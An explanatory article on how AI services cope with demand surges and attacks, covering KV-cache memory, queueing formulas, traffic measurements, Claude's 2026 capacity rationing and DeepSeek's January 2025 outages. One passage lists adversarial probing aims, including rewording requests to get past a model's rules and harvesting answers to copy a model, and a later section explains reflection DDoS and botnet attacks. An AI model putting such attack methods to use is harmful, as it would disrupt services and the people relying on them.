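# How AI services stay up, or fail, under surges of demand and adversarial probing

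## How an AI service answers a request, and what it can run out of

An AI service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large language model together with the computers that run it for other people. A language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens, units of text that are each about a word or part of one. It runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. People reach the model through a website or an app, and other software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for requests and answers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) puts the company's active users at 1 billion and describes a world in which demand for models grows faster than the capacity to serve them.

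An AI service can fail because too many people or programs use it at once, because its own machinery overloads it, or because somebody sends requests meant to exhaust it, exploit it or copy its model. How it fails depends on how the system processes each request.

### From the user's device to the GPU

*How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, an article in the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo based on conversations with OpenAI engineers, traces a request to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps, using tools along the way. Software on the user's machine gathers the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends them to the API. There, ordinary processors check that the request is well formed, identify the sender, apply the rate limits and convert the text into tokens, which go to the GPUs. At the same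 time, the API starts its safety classifiers, which look for content such as cyberattacks or bioweapons. They run while the main model is still working through the prompt, so they add little or no waiting. As new tokens come back, the API turns them into text and sends it on piece by piece.

An agent repeats this process many times. Codex makes dozens of requests to fix one bug, according to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026), so one person's instruction can produce as many requests as dozens of people each asking a question.

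Login stops a request only if the sender's credentials are bad. The rate limit caps how much one account may use in a given time. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, according to its *Rate limits*. The lowest standard limits for its model Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one a second. Anthropic also sets ramp limits on how fast usage may grow. An account may go one step above its recent peak each minute, so a customer far below the ordinary limits can still be refused for growing too suddenly.

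OpenAI softened this hard stop for Codex and its video generator Sora. Cohen (2026) explains in *Beyond rate limits* that the system decides on each request in real time, drawing first on the user's ordinary allowance and then on purchased credits. According to Cohen, OpenAI didn't simply raise the limits because it would have lost its means of smoothing demand and run out of capacity to serve everyone.

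A request that passes these checks needs a machine. OpenAI chooses among its sites by geography, free capacity and chip type, and among the machines in a cluster by load, conversation length and whether a machine already holds stored work from that conversation. Spreading load can conflict with reusing stored work. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) describe this conflict on a commercial platform that hosts thousands of models. The router kept a user's requests mostly on one server in quiet hours but spread them across many in busy hours. Each of those servers then stored its own copy of much the same material, so the platform used its memory least efficiently when memory was scarcest.

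If the chosen server is full, the request waits. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, by default queues requests that don't fit in its running batch (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026, *CAP-AND-TRACK*).

### Prefill, decode and the memory they fill

Once the request gets its turn, the model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass or a few large chunks, which takes a lot of computing power. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the server keeps intermediate results for each token in GPU memory to avoid recalculating them at every step. This store is called the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two sets of numbers it holds). It grows with every token of the answer, and the server frees the space only when the request ends.

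One decode step for one request uses a small fraction of a GPU's computing capacity. Servers therefore use continuous batching. They process many requests together, generating one token for each per step, and add new requests as soon as others finish. This keeps the GPU busy, but each request in the batch has its own growing cache. When the caches no longer fit in GPU memory, the server must remove a running request from it and later restore or repeat the work. This is called eviction, or preemption.

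In *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), researchers at MIT, Columbia and Peking University contrast this with a service that labels images. An image passes through the network once, and the server can then discard it. An ordinary web page is similar, since the server assembles it, sends it and is done, usually after using a predictable amount of computing resources. But a request to a language model may fit in memory when it starts and no longer fit a few hundred tokens later, simply because it has kept running.

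The length of the answer is also unknown at the start. Novotny and colleagues report that even predictors trained to estimate it do so poorly. Anthropic's API accounts for this by estimating only input tokens when a request begins and counting output tokens as the model produces them. The server therefore has to decide whether to admit a request before the answer's length is known. If it admits whatever fits now, the caches may overflow later, but if it reserves room for the longest possible answer, much of an expensive GPU goes unused.

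Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, turned this growth into a formula for capacity, the highest rate of requests a server can complete over a sustained period. They add up the tokens a request keeps in memory at every step of its life and call the sum g. Then:

capacity = M / (b × average g)

Here M is the number of tokens the memory can hold and b is the time one step takes. For example, a server might process a 1,000-token prompt in two chunks of 500 and generate a 200-token answer. Prefill adds 500 + 1,000 to g, and decode adds 1,001 + 1,002 and so on up to 1,200, which is 220,100, for a total of 221,600. A GPU with room for 500,000 tokens that takes 20 steps a second could complete about 45 such requests a second. If the answers run to 400 tokens, g rises to 481,700 and capacity falls by more than half, to about 21 requests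 a second, even if requests arrive at the same rate.

On real GPUs, the predictions of Nie and colleagues were typically within 10% of the measured capacity. They proved that if requests arrive faster than the predicted limit, the backlog grows without end under any scheduling policy. They also proved that a server stays stable just below the limit, but that proof relies on the more generous assumption that the server can move caches out of GPU memory without overhead when space runs short. A server that discards caches instead wastes some of its work, so operators do better to treat the formula as an upper limit.

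### Why waiting grows steeply near capacity

Users notice trouble well before a service reaches its limit. The simplest formula in queueing theory shows why. For one server with random arrivals, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Little's law gives a second quantity: the average number of requests present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. A server that completes 10 requests a second when busy yields these figures:

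| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number present |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 1 |
| 9 | 1 s | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 s | 99 |

Increasing arrivals by 10%, from 9 to 9.9, makes the wait ten times as long because requests arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time. If they came at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a second, no request would have to wait. Random arrivals leave the server idle at some moments and overloaded at others, and it cannot save the idle time for later. The closer the arrival rate gets to the service rate, the less spare capacity the server has to clear one cluster of requests before the next arrives.

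The formula doesn't apply above capacity, because the queue keeps growing. If 20 requests a second arrive at this server for one minute, it completes 600 and leaves 600 waiting. If arrivals then fall back to 9 a second, the backlog shrinks by only one request a second and takes ten minutes to clear.

Little's law applies far more generally than the queue formula, and it shows why slower answers require more memory. If 10 requests a second start and each takes 20 seconds to answer, 200 are running at any moment, each with its own KV cache. If answers slow to 40 seconds, the server needs memory for 400 caches.

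The queue formula assumes that a server handles one request at a time, but a GPU handles a batch. It also treats the service rate as fixed, although longer answers lower it and eviction can lower it further. It assumes that nobody gives up waiting or sends a request again. Finally, it assumes that requests arrive randomly around a constant average. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) rejects that assumption for chatbots, where traffic comes in sudden spikes and lulls. The shape of the curve is still a sound guide to AI services, but the times in the table do not predict those of any particular service.

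### What measured traffic looks like

Nixon and colleagues released a request-by-request record of traffic on the platform they studied. It covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users in the year to April 2026. The average request had about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens, but prompts ranged from roughly a hundred tokens to a hundred thousand, so an operator can learn little about the load from the number of requests. For most models, requests arrived more unevenly than they would at random, and busy periods tended to follow other busy periods. About half of the repeat requests from one user to one model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, so they came from software rather than a person typing.

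In the same data, overloaded servers on that platform were slow to start an answer but then produced it at close to normal speed. The time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins to appear, rose sharply once a server passed a high load, especially for long prompts. Decode took up most of a request's duration, but its length depended mainly on the length of the answer, however busy the server was.

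*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests from a global marketplace for models, second by second. In the steadiest group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried nearly 9.5% of the requests. For small models, that share at times reached up to 15–18%. Some of this unevenness is chance. The marketplace averaged about 140 requests a second, and if its four groups of models had shared these equally, purely random arrivals would have put about 7% of requests into the busiest 5% of seconds. The rest is real bunching, which is noticeable in the steadiest group and severe in the small models.

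The obvious remedy is to buy more GPUs than the average load requires. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenScale*, tested this against traces that included traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They count as a burst any traffic above the running average of about a minute. One Azure trace was in a burst 47% of the time, for 2.3 seconds on average, which is not unusual, since most fluctuating quantities are above their average nearly half the time. The harder problem is the size of the bursts. Lai and colleagues modelled a service whose capacity was a multiple of the running average. In one trace, about 25% of requests exceeded what the service could handle even at three times the average. Many of these would have waited briefly rather than failed, but an operator who paid for triple capacity would still have had queues at some times and idle GPUs at others.

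Adding machines on demand is too slow for bursts this short. A new instance of a model takes 3 to 10 seconds to start, by the estimate Lai and colleagues use, and the average burst on Azure was over by then. In one experiment, they ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs and doubled arrivals from 8 to 16 requests a second for four seconds. The prefill GPUs ran short of computing power almost at once, which delayed the first tokens. Memory on the decode GPUs filled up only later. Their remedy uses decode GPUs for prefill during a burst. It cut the share of requests that missed their time targets from 12–87% under earlier systems to 4–23%.

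The gap between average and peak load is just as much of a problem over longer periods. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Novotny and colleagues run a system that sends posts and live video to models for analysis. For one of its tasks, the average load over three months needed 25 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The busiest hour would have needed at least 99, and a new copy of the model took over two minutes to load. Meta can use far fewer than 99 because no user is waiting, so less urgent work can wait in a queue until the peak has passed. A chat service can't delay its work in this way because its users are waiting for replies.

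These measurements probably understate the load that agents place on a service. According to the survey in *TraceLab* (2026), most published traces record chat, API calls or code completion, and lack the long contexts and rapid chains of tool use of coding agents.

### How a service fails, and what probing is for

The simplest way for an AI service to fail is to refuse a request. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists code 429 for an account that has exceeded its limits and code 529 for a service that is overloaded, whichever account sends the request. Chat users see a message about capacity constraints instead. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages* classes these refusals as normal load management, not outages, and the company leaves them off its status page. An operator may reasonably turn some requests away so that the rest get through, a practice known as load shedding, but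 anyone who judges reliability by the status page alone will not count these refusals.

Delay can be worse than refusal, because the service keeps working on answers that will arrive too late. Novotny and colleagues replayed traffic against a server with no limit on how many requests it admitted. The server stayed busy, but its goodput, the rate of requests completed in time to be useful, fell to zero. Late answers also lead to new requests. Anthropic's official software library retries a failed request twice by default, with growing pauses. Retries on a large scale can sustain a metastable failure, one that keeps itself going after its trigger has passed.

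A service can also fail while appearing to work. It may return wrong or poorer answers under load, or leak data, for instance by showing one user part of another user's conversation. Neither failure produces an error code, so users may mistake a bad answer for a good one and operators may learn of the fault late.

Some requests set out to cause such failures or to find other weaknesses. This is adversarial probing, and it has three aims:

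- Exhausting the service. An exhaustion attack uses requests that cost the operator far more than the sender, such as a short prompt that draws out an enormous answer and fills the KV cache.
- Getting past the rules. The sender rewords a request until the model produces something its maker trained it to withhold.
- Copying the model. The sender collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them.

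Only attacks meant to exhaust the service need to strain its machines. A request that tests the rules or harvests an answer may look much like an ordinary request and use about as much computing power.

Operators can use two kinds of limits to protect a service against surges and probing. A capability restriction limits what a model can or will do, whoever uses it. Examples include training a model to decline certain requests and using a classifier to cut off dangerous answers, as OpenAI does for some of its models. An access limit restricts who may use the model, how much or how fast, without changing the model itself. Neither replaces the other, because a million harmless requests can still overload a service whose model declines every dangerous one, and a strict rate limit does not prevent a harmful answer to a request that falls within it.

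A single access limit often serves several purposes. Anthropic gives both misuse and capacity as reasons for its rate limits, and starts new customers on lower ones partly to prevent fraud. These limits apply to accounts or organisations, and one actor may hold many. Nixon and colleagues found that large groups of users on the platform they studied became active on the same model at the same time. They suggest that one possible explanation is that somebody was splitting traffic across several accounts to stay under the limits.

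## Claude in 2026: a surge in demand and limits by time of day

In early 2026, demand for Claude exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had set aside for it. The company limited how much subscribers could use, most tightly during the busiest hours, and then rented much more hardware. Claude also had frequent outages that year, and Anthropic attributed some of them to causes other than the surge in users.

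### Three outages in January

On 12 and 13 January, Opus 4.5 users encountered errors for about two hours in total. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes the errors to a configuration mismatch between servers. The mismatch caused the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, to send too many to some of them. Those servers overloaded regardless of how much capacity the others had.

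The next day, Anthropic deployed a change that temporarily reduced its serving capacity, according to its *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Engineers began rolling out a fix an hour after the first public notice, but by 10:16 UTC they were working on the problem again, and they did not have a lasting fix in place until 13:31. Anthropic said the whole disruption lasted about four hours.

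Only the outage of 21 January was clearly caused by too much demand. Anthropic explained in *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) that it had allocated too little computing capacity to the model for almost an hour and a half. The errors began at about 14:00 UTC, and the first public notice followed 44 minutes later. Engineers ended the outage by adding serving resources, so Anthropic evidently had machines it could bring in quickly but had not assigned them to Sonnet 4.5. It promised to improve its monitoring to spot such shortages earlier. The errors started at about 6 a.m. in California, within the hours that Anthropic began to ration two months later.

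Customers saw much the same errors in all three outages. More spare capacity might have made each one less severe, but it would not have corrected a faulty configuration or a bad deployment.

### The influx of users and the outage of 2 March

In late February, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on US defence networks. Anthropic had reportedly refused similar military uses, and Claude rose to the top of the app store rankings, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026), an issue of Ken Yeung's newsletter The AI Economy, also attributes the demand to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and to new products such as Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Neither article measures how much each factor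 contributed to the demand.

On Monday 2 March, many people could not use Claude. Anthropic's incident log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), begins at 11:49 UTC. Half an hour later the company wrote that the API was working as intended and that the problems were with the website and with logging in and out. At 13:37 it added that some API methods were failing too. It declared the incident over at 15:47, but less than twelve hours later it was investigating another, logged as *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026).

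The log of 2 March doesn't include a cause. Tom's Guide reported that "unprecedented demand" brought Claude down, and attributed the phrase to Anthropic. It also inferred that the systems behind the API had stayed stable while the consumer services failed, but this is partly inconsistent with the log.

Demand is still a plausible cause. New users all have to sign up and log in, and ordinary servers and databases handle that work, not GPUs. A surge of users can therefore bring down a service that has plenty of GPU capacity to answer their questions. If logging in was the bottleneck, more GPUs would not have helped.

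### How often Claude failed that spring

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a site where people report services that are not working for them. Ookla analysed US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a disruption day for each day a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The four services had 6 disruption days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

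Ookla counts a disruption when a day's reports exceed ten times the service's own median, so these figures do not mean that Claude was down for 39 days or was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's median in April 2026 was 1,166 reports a day, so against that median it would have needed more than 11,660 to register a disruption. Claude's threshold was probably far lower, because it drew almost no reports in early 2025. The count also suggests a low threshold. Claude's 39 days are 43% of the quarter, so if Ookla had taken the median from that quarter alone, half the days would have been at or below the median and nearly all the rest more than ten times higher, which is hard to believe. A median that includes the quiet months of 2025 would explain the count, but a service that gains users will exceed a threshold based on such a median more often, even if it fails no more often than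 before.

User reports also combine different problems. A broken login and a newly tightened usage limit can look alike to someone locked out of Claude, and Ookla listed demand-management policies among the things that users experience as an outage. ChatGPT drew the most reports in a single day, about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, which was more than a fifth of what Claude drew in the first quarter of 2026.

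Anthropic's own uptime figures are a better guide. Its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, while the 99.99% standard the report used for comparison would allow 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

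### Limits by the week and by the hour

A Claude subscriber pays a fixed monthly price for an allowance of use. The main individual plans are Pro and the larger Max, which comes in two sizes, 5x and 20x. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that Claude Code has two limits. One restricts short, intense bursts of use over a five-hour window that opens with the user's first message. The other restricts sustained heavy use over a week.

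Anthropic added the weekly limit in August 2025. It expected the limit to affect less than 5% of subscribers, according to the announcement reproduced in Willison (2025). Some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

Neither limit depended on the time of day, so a subscriber could stay within both and still send every request at the busiest hour. In March 2026, Anthropic began to address this, at first by rewarding off-peak use. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance outside peak hours, which it defined in *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. That is morning on the American east coast and afternoon in Europe, when office workers in both places are at their desks. The extra use did not count towards the weekly limit.

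On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced on X that subscribers on the free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowance faster during those same peak hours. A request at eight in the morning would use more of the allowance than the same request at eight in the evening. The weekly limits stayed the same. Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Pro subscribers would be affected most, and only about 2% of those on Max 20x would notice a real difference.

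Users were angry about both the limit and how they learned of it. PiunikaWeb describes days of unanswered complaints before the post appeared. The change also seemed to conflict with the terms of the promotion, which still had two days to run. Those terms kept peak-hour allowances unchanged until 28 March, when standard levels would return at all hours. Shihipar called the change "frustrating" and replied that Anthropic had made its systems more efficient to soften the effect. Some users came to suspect that Anthropic was also saving computing power by making Claude's answers worse, but a spokesperson said the company does not degrade its models to serve demand (Fortune, 2026).

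### Why moving work to other hours helps

An operator needs enough machines to cover its busiest hour. Suppose a service needs 150 servers during a six-hour peak and 90 during the other 18 hours. If users shift 20 servers' worth of work out of the peak and spread it evenly over the rest of the day, the service needs 130 servers at the peak and about 97 at other times. It does the same work each day with 13% fewer machines.

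The reduction in waiting time can be much larger. If the simple server described earlier were running at 99% of capacity, moving one request in eleven to another hour would cut the delay by nine-tenths.

Shihipar advised running token-intensive background jobs off-peak. These jobs are the easiest to move, since an agent can work through a large body of code at night as well as in the morning, while someone who asks a question usually wants the answer right away. Yeung compared Anthropic to a power company that asks households to save electricity to avoid blackouts, and wondered whether teams would reschedule their work around a chatbot's peak hours.

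Shifting work to other hours cannot fix a shortage that lasts all day. In the example, the average load is 105 servers, so an operator with only 100 would fall behind however its users arranged their work. Customers who move to quiet hours may also compete with Anthropic's own training runs. The company schedules these around peak hours, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

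### Limits on outside agents

Anthropic next limited which software people could use with a subscription. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that coding agents can send thousands of requests, far more than a person types in a day. Many subscribers ran such agents through OpenClaw, an open-source harness (a program that gives a model tasks and tools and keeps it working).

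From noon Pacific time on 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered such outside harnesses. Anthropic told customers in an email, quoted in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that they would have to pay for this use separately. The rule applied first to OpenClaw, with other harnesses to follow. Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's own agents, stayed within the subscription. The company offered a one-time credit, worth $200 for the Team subscriber who received that email.

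Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, written by a subscriber, reports that the email cited capacity constraints and the priority of core products. The subscriber's assistant would now have cost $25 to $50 a day. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

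Capacity explains only part of this rule. The existing limits already capped these subscribers' use, but a company can set generous limits at a fixed price only if most customers leave part of their allowance unused, and an agent that runs all day leaves little. That is a good reason to charge for heavy automated use, but it does not explain why a light user of OpenClaw had to pay extra while a heavy user of Claude Code did not. The rule also favoured Anthropic's own products.

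In May, Anthropic announced that it would again let subscribers use outside tools through their plans, with a separate allowance. According to the maker of the code editor Zed, subscribers would get a monthly credit from 15 June of $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x, and would pay standard API rates for anything beyond it. The credit would also cover some automated use of Claude Code itself. This brought the boundary between the two allowances closer to the real difference in load, which is between a person at a keyboard and a program running alone. Many subscribers were still unhappy. Axios found the replies to the announcement full of criticism, including the word "gaslighting", and some people said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

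### New capacity in May

Anthropic could not quickly buy enough capacity to end the shortage, because AI companies have to order much of their capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's caution a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo that CNBC obtained. OpenAI is a rival, but Amodei himself said at a company event on 6 May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen something more like eightyfold growth in revenue and usage, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. He gave no exact period, so the figure is only a rough indication of how far growth exceeded the plan.

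The same day, Anthropic published *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Within the month, it would gain all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic immediately doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models considerably. It also ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max accounts. The announcement did not mention free accounts, which the March change had also covered.

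Anthropic loosened the spring limits on the day it announced new machines and gave the machines as the reason, which is the strongest evidence that the limits were due to a lack of capacity. On 13 May it also temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, and it later extended the increase to August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

Other agreements would take longer to deliver. Amazon was to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom were to start supplying another 5 gigawatts in 2027.

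### Outages and limits after May

Claude became more reliable over the summer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* provides the last of these figures, and the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, provides the one for late April. All of them are based on Anthropic's own published numbers.

| 90 days ending | Uptime of the Claude API | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 98.95% | about 23 hours |
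| Late April | 99.05% | about 20 hours |
| 4 September | 99.5% | about 11 hours |

The API thus lost about half as much time as in the spring. OpenAI's APIs were up 99.94% of the time, losing a little over an hour. The arrival of new machines may explain the improvement, but the percentages don't prove it. They also leave out the requests that Anthropic turns away as part of normal load management.

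Outages continued even after the SpaceX announcement. ThousandEyes' *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026) records one on 23 June, about seven weeks later. On 28 August, Anthropic blamed an upstream cloud provider for problems with Cowork and the web version of Claude Code. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceX's Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Much of the press coverage pointed to a fault at a Microsoft data centre region that all three use, but Notebookcheck found no such entry in Microsoft's public incident history. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause.

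The shortage also continued. On 18 August, Anthropic extended the 50% increase in weekly limits to the end of the month, said it hoped to make the increase permanent and warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. On 29 August, it said it would instead raise the standard weekly limits permanently by 25% from 14 September and keep the temporary 50% increase until then. Subscribers' weekly limits would therefore fall from 150% to 125% of the original standard limits, a cut of 17%.

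Anthropic stated the 17% figure itself, in a second post in the same thread. According to *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026), the first post drew 5.4 million views and a correction from other users. Some headlines mentioned only the increase, including *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026). The developer Manton Reece had to read the announcement a few times before concluding that it was "actually bad news" (Reece (2026) quotes both posts). Paddo blamed the confusion partly on customers who, after four months of extensions, had come to treat a temporary level as the normal one. The new limits were lower than those in July but still higher than those in March.

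Errors were frequent in November. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists six incidents between 10 and 16 November, though two of them concerned purchases and a connection to Microsoft 365. Another monitoring site, IsAIDownNow, published timelines of the next four, starting with *Claude problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) and followed by pages for 23, 24 and 27 November.

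| Date | Start, UTC | Start, Pacific time | Models with errors | First notice to fix | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 09:11 | 1:11 a.m. | Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | 13 min | 23 min |
| 23 November | 09:50 | 1:50 a.m. | Many models | 18 min | 78 min |
| 24 November | 17:20 | 9:20 a.m. | Haiku 5.5 | 8 min | 32 min |
| 27 November | 10:34 | 2:34 a.m. | Fable 5.2 | 6 min | 16 min |

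Three of the four incidents began between one and three in the morning in California, at hours when Anthropic had offered double allowances in March. That counts against peak demand as the cause, although it was mid-morning in much of Europe and Claude's busy hours may have shifted since the spring. The quick fixes suggest faulty software or settings more than a lack of hardware, but engineers had also ended the shortage of 21 January within an hour of the first notice by adding machines. Anthropic has not named a cause in its public updates on the four.

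On 2 December, Anthropic was slow to apply credits that customers had bought, and some customers remained blocked from Claude after paying for more use. Because Anthropic meters access so closely, it depends on its billing system as well as its GPUs to keep Claude available. The disruption lasted an hour and a quarter, and the models did not cause it.

The new capacity therefore ended the peak-hour rationing of Claude Code and probably helped to halve the API's downtime, but outages and the shortage continued. More money alone is unlikely to end them soon. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an article on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing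 and infrastructure for research and future models. How much capacity customers get depends partly on how Anthropic divides its computers between serving them and developing the next model.

Some of the relief is also temporary. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys more expensive computing power at short notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the amended prospectus in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), it bought $5.0 billion of this in a single quarter. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the SpaceX arrangement as early as January 2027, before much of the capacity meant to replace it is due to arrive.

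## DeepSeek in January 2025: a surge and an attack at once

Anthropic's shortage in 2026 came from demand by its own customers, while DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, faced both a rush of new users and a series of attacks in the same week of January 2025. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the disruption each caused.

### The last week of January

On Monday 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost, according to *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) by NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) describes specialists talking about R1 for days before the wider public noticed. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's free app chart, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek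 claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*.

The table lists DeepSeek's outages alongside the attacks whose timing security firms recorded. The data on short outages come from IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) and its companion pages, which copy notices from DeepSeek's status page.

| Beijing time | DeepSeek's notices | Attacks recorded by security firms |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Jan, 13:12 | | Attack on the API |
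| 26 Jan, 22:59–23:39 | Website and API down | |
| 27 Jan, 10:55–14:21 | API down | |
| 27 Jan, 14:37–16:43 | Website and API down | |
| 27 Jan, 18:09 | | Attack on the API |
| 27 Jan, 20:16–21:32 | Login and sign-up failing | |
| 27 Jan, 21:33 | Start of a 12-day incident | |
| 28 Jan, 00:19 | First mention of attacks | |
| 28 Jan, 03:00–04:00 | | Peak of the attacks that day |
| 28 Jan, 13:12 and 15:01 | | Attacks on the website, chat and API |
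| 30 Jan, about 01:00 and 02:00 | | Two waves from botnets |

In its 00:19 notice, posted while it was still Monday in Europe and America, DeepSeek (2025) blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and said that it was temporarily limiting registrations. In the Chinese text, it said only that registration might be busy. A notice on the company's website restricted registration to people with Chinese (+86) phone numbers, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Sign-ups soon reopened with a warning to wait and try again, but people were still having trouble registering on Tuesday.

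DeepSeek applied several fixes that week, the last just after midnight on 1 February, and declared the incident over on 8 February. Three minutes later it opened another incident under the same name, which lasted until 26 February. This time the notice, as copied by IsDown, didn't mention attacks and said that DeepSeek was "working hard to optimize the system".

### How the attacks worked

A denial-of-service attack sends a service so much traffic that real users cannot get through. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines, so the operator can't stop it by blocking one address.

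The simplest attacks on DeepSeek used reflection. The attacker sends short queries to public machines, such as the servers that tell computers the time, and forges the return address so that the much longer replies go to the victim. If the replies were 50 times as long as the queries, an attacker who sent 20 megabits a second would direct a gigabit a second at the victim. The flood fills the victim's network connection, and the GPUs may sit idle because real requests no longer arrive. Filters can remove much of this traffic, since a chatbot should not be receiving long replies from time servers it never contacted.

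NSFOCUS detected seven waves of such attacks between 20 and 28 January. The first hit the chat service on the evening of R1's release. The two waves against chat lasted over an hour on average, and the three against the API averaged 35 minutes. DeepSeek then moved its services to a new network address, where two more waves hit on 28 January, lasting over half an hour on average.

XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, told the state newspaper Global Times that from 27 January the attackers' main method changed to one that is harder to filter. *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) reports that they sent web requests through intermediary machines, or proxies, to imitate normal users. A server has to do some work on each request before it can tell that the request is fake. XLab also saw many attempts to guess passwords, all from US addresses.

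Two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attack on DeepSeek on 30 January. A botnet is a network of infected devices that an attacker can command together. XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands as on 28 January, sent through 16 control servers, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). Both botnets regularly carry out attacks for hire, so XLab concluded that somebody had paid for this one. Tencent Technical Engineering's *Inside the RapperBot DDoS Botnet* lists DeepSeek among RapperBot's targets. It reports that US authorities later dismantled the botnet and in August 2025 arrested a 22-year-old man from Oregon as its alleged operator, but the arrest does not show who ordered the attack on DeepSeek.

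The size of the attacks is unclear. NSFOCUS published their durations but not the volume of traffic, and XLab counted commands and source addresses, of which it saw hundreds to thousands. A hundred times as many commands need not mean a hundred times as much traffic. But even a small attack can do damage. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against DDoS attacks, says 100 megabits a second can overwhelm a server. The attacks on DeepSeek were long by recent standards, since 96% of the network-level attacks that Cloudflare stopped in the third quarter of 2026 ended within ten minutes.

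### Telling an attack from a crowd

DeepSeek was certainly under attack, since forged queries to time servers and attack commands to a botnet don't come from ordinary users. It is much less certain that the attacks caused the outages.

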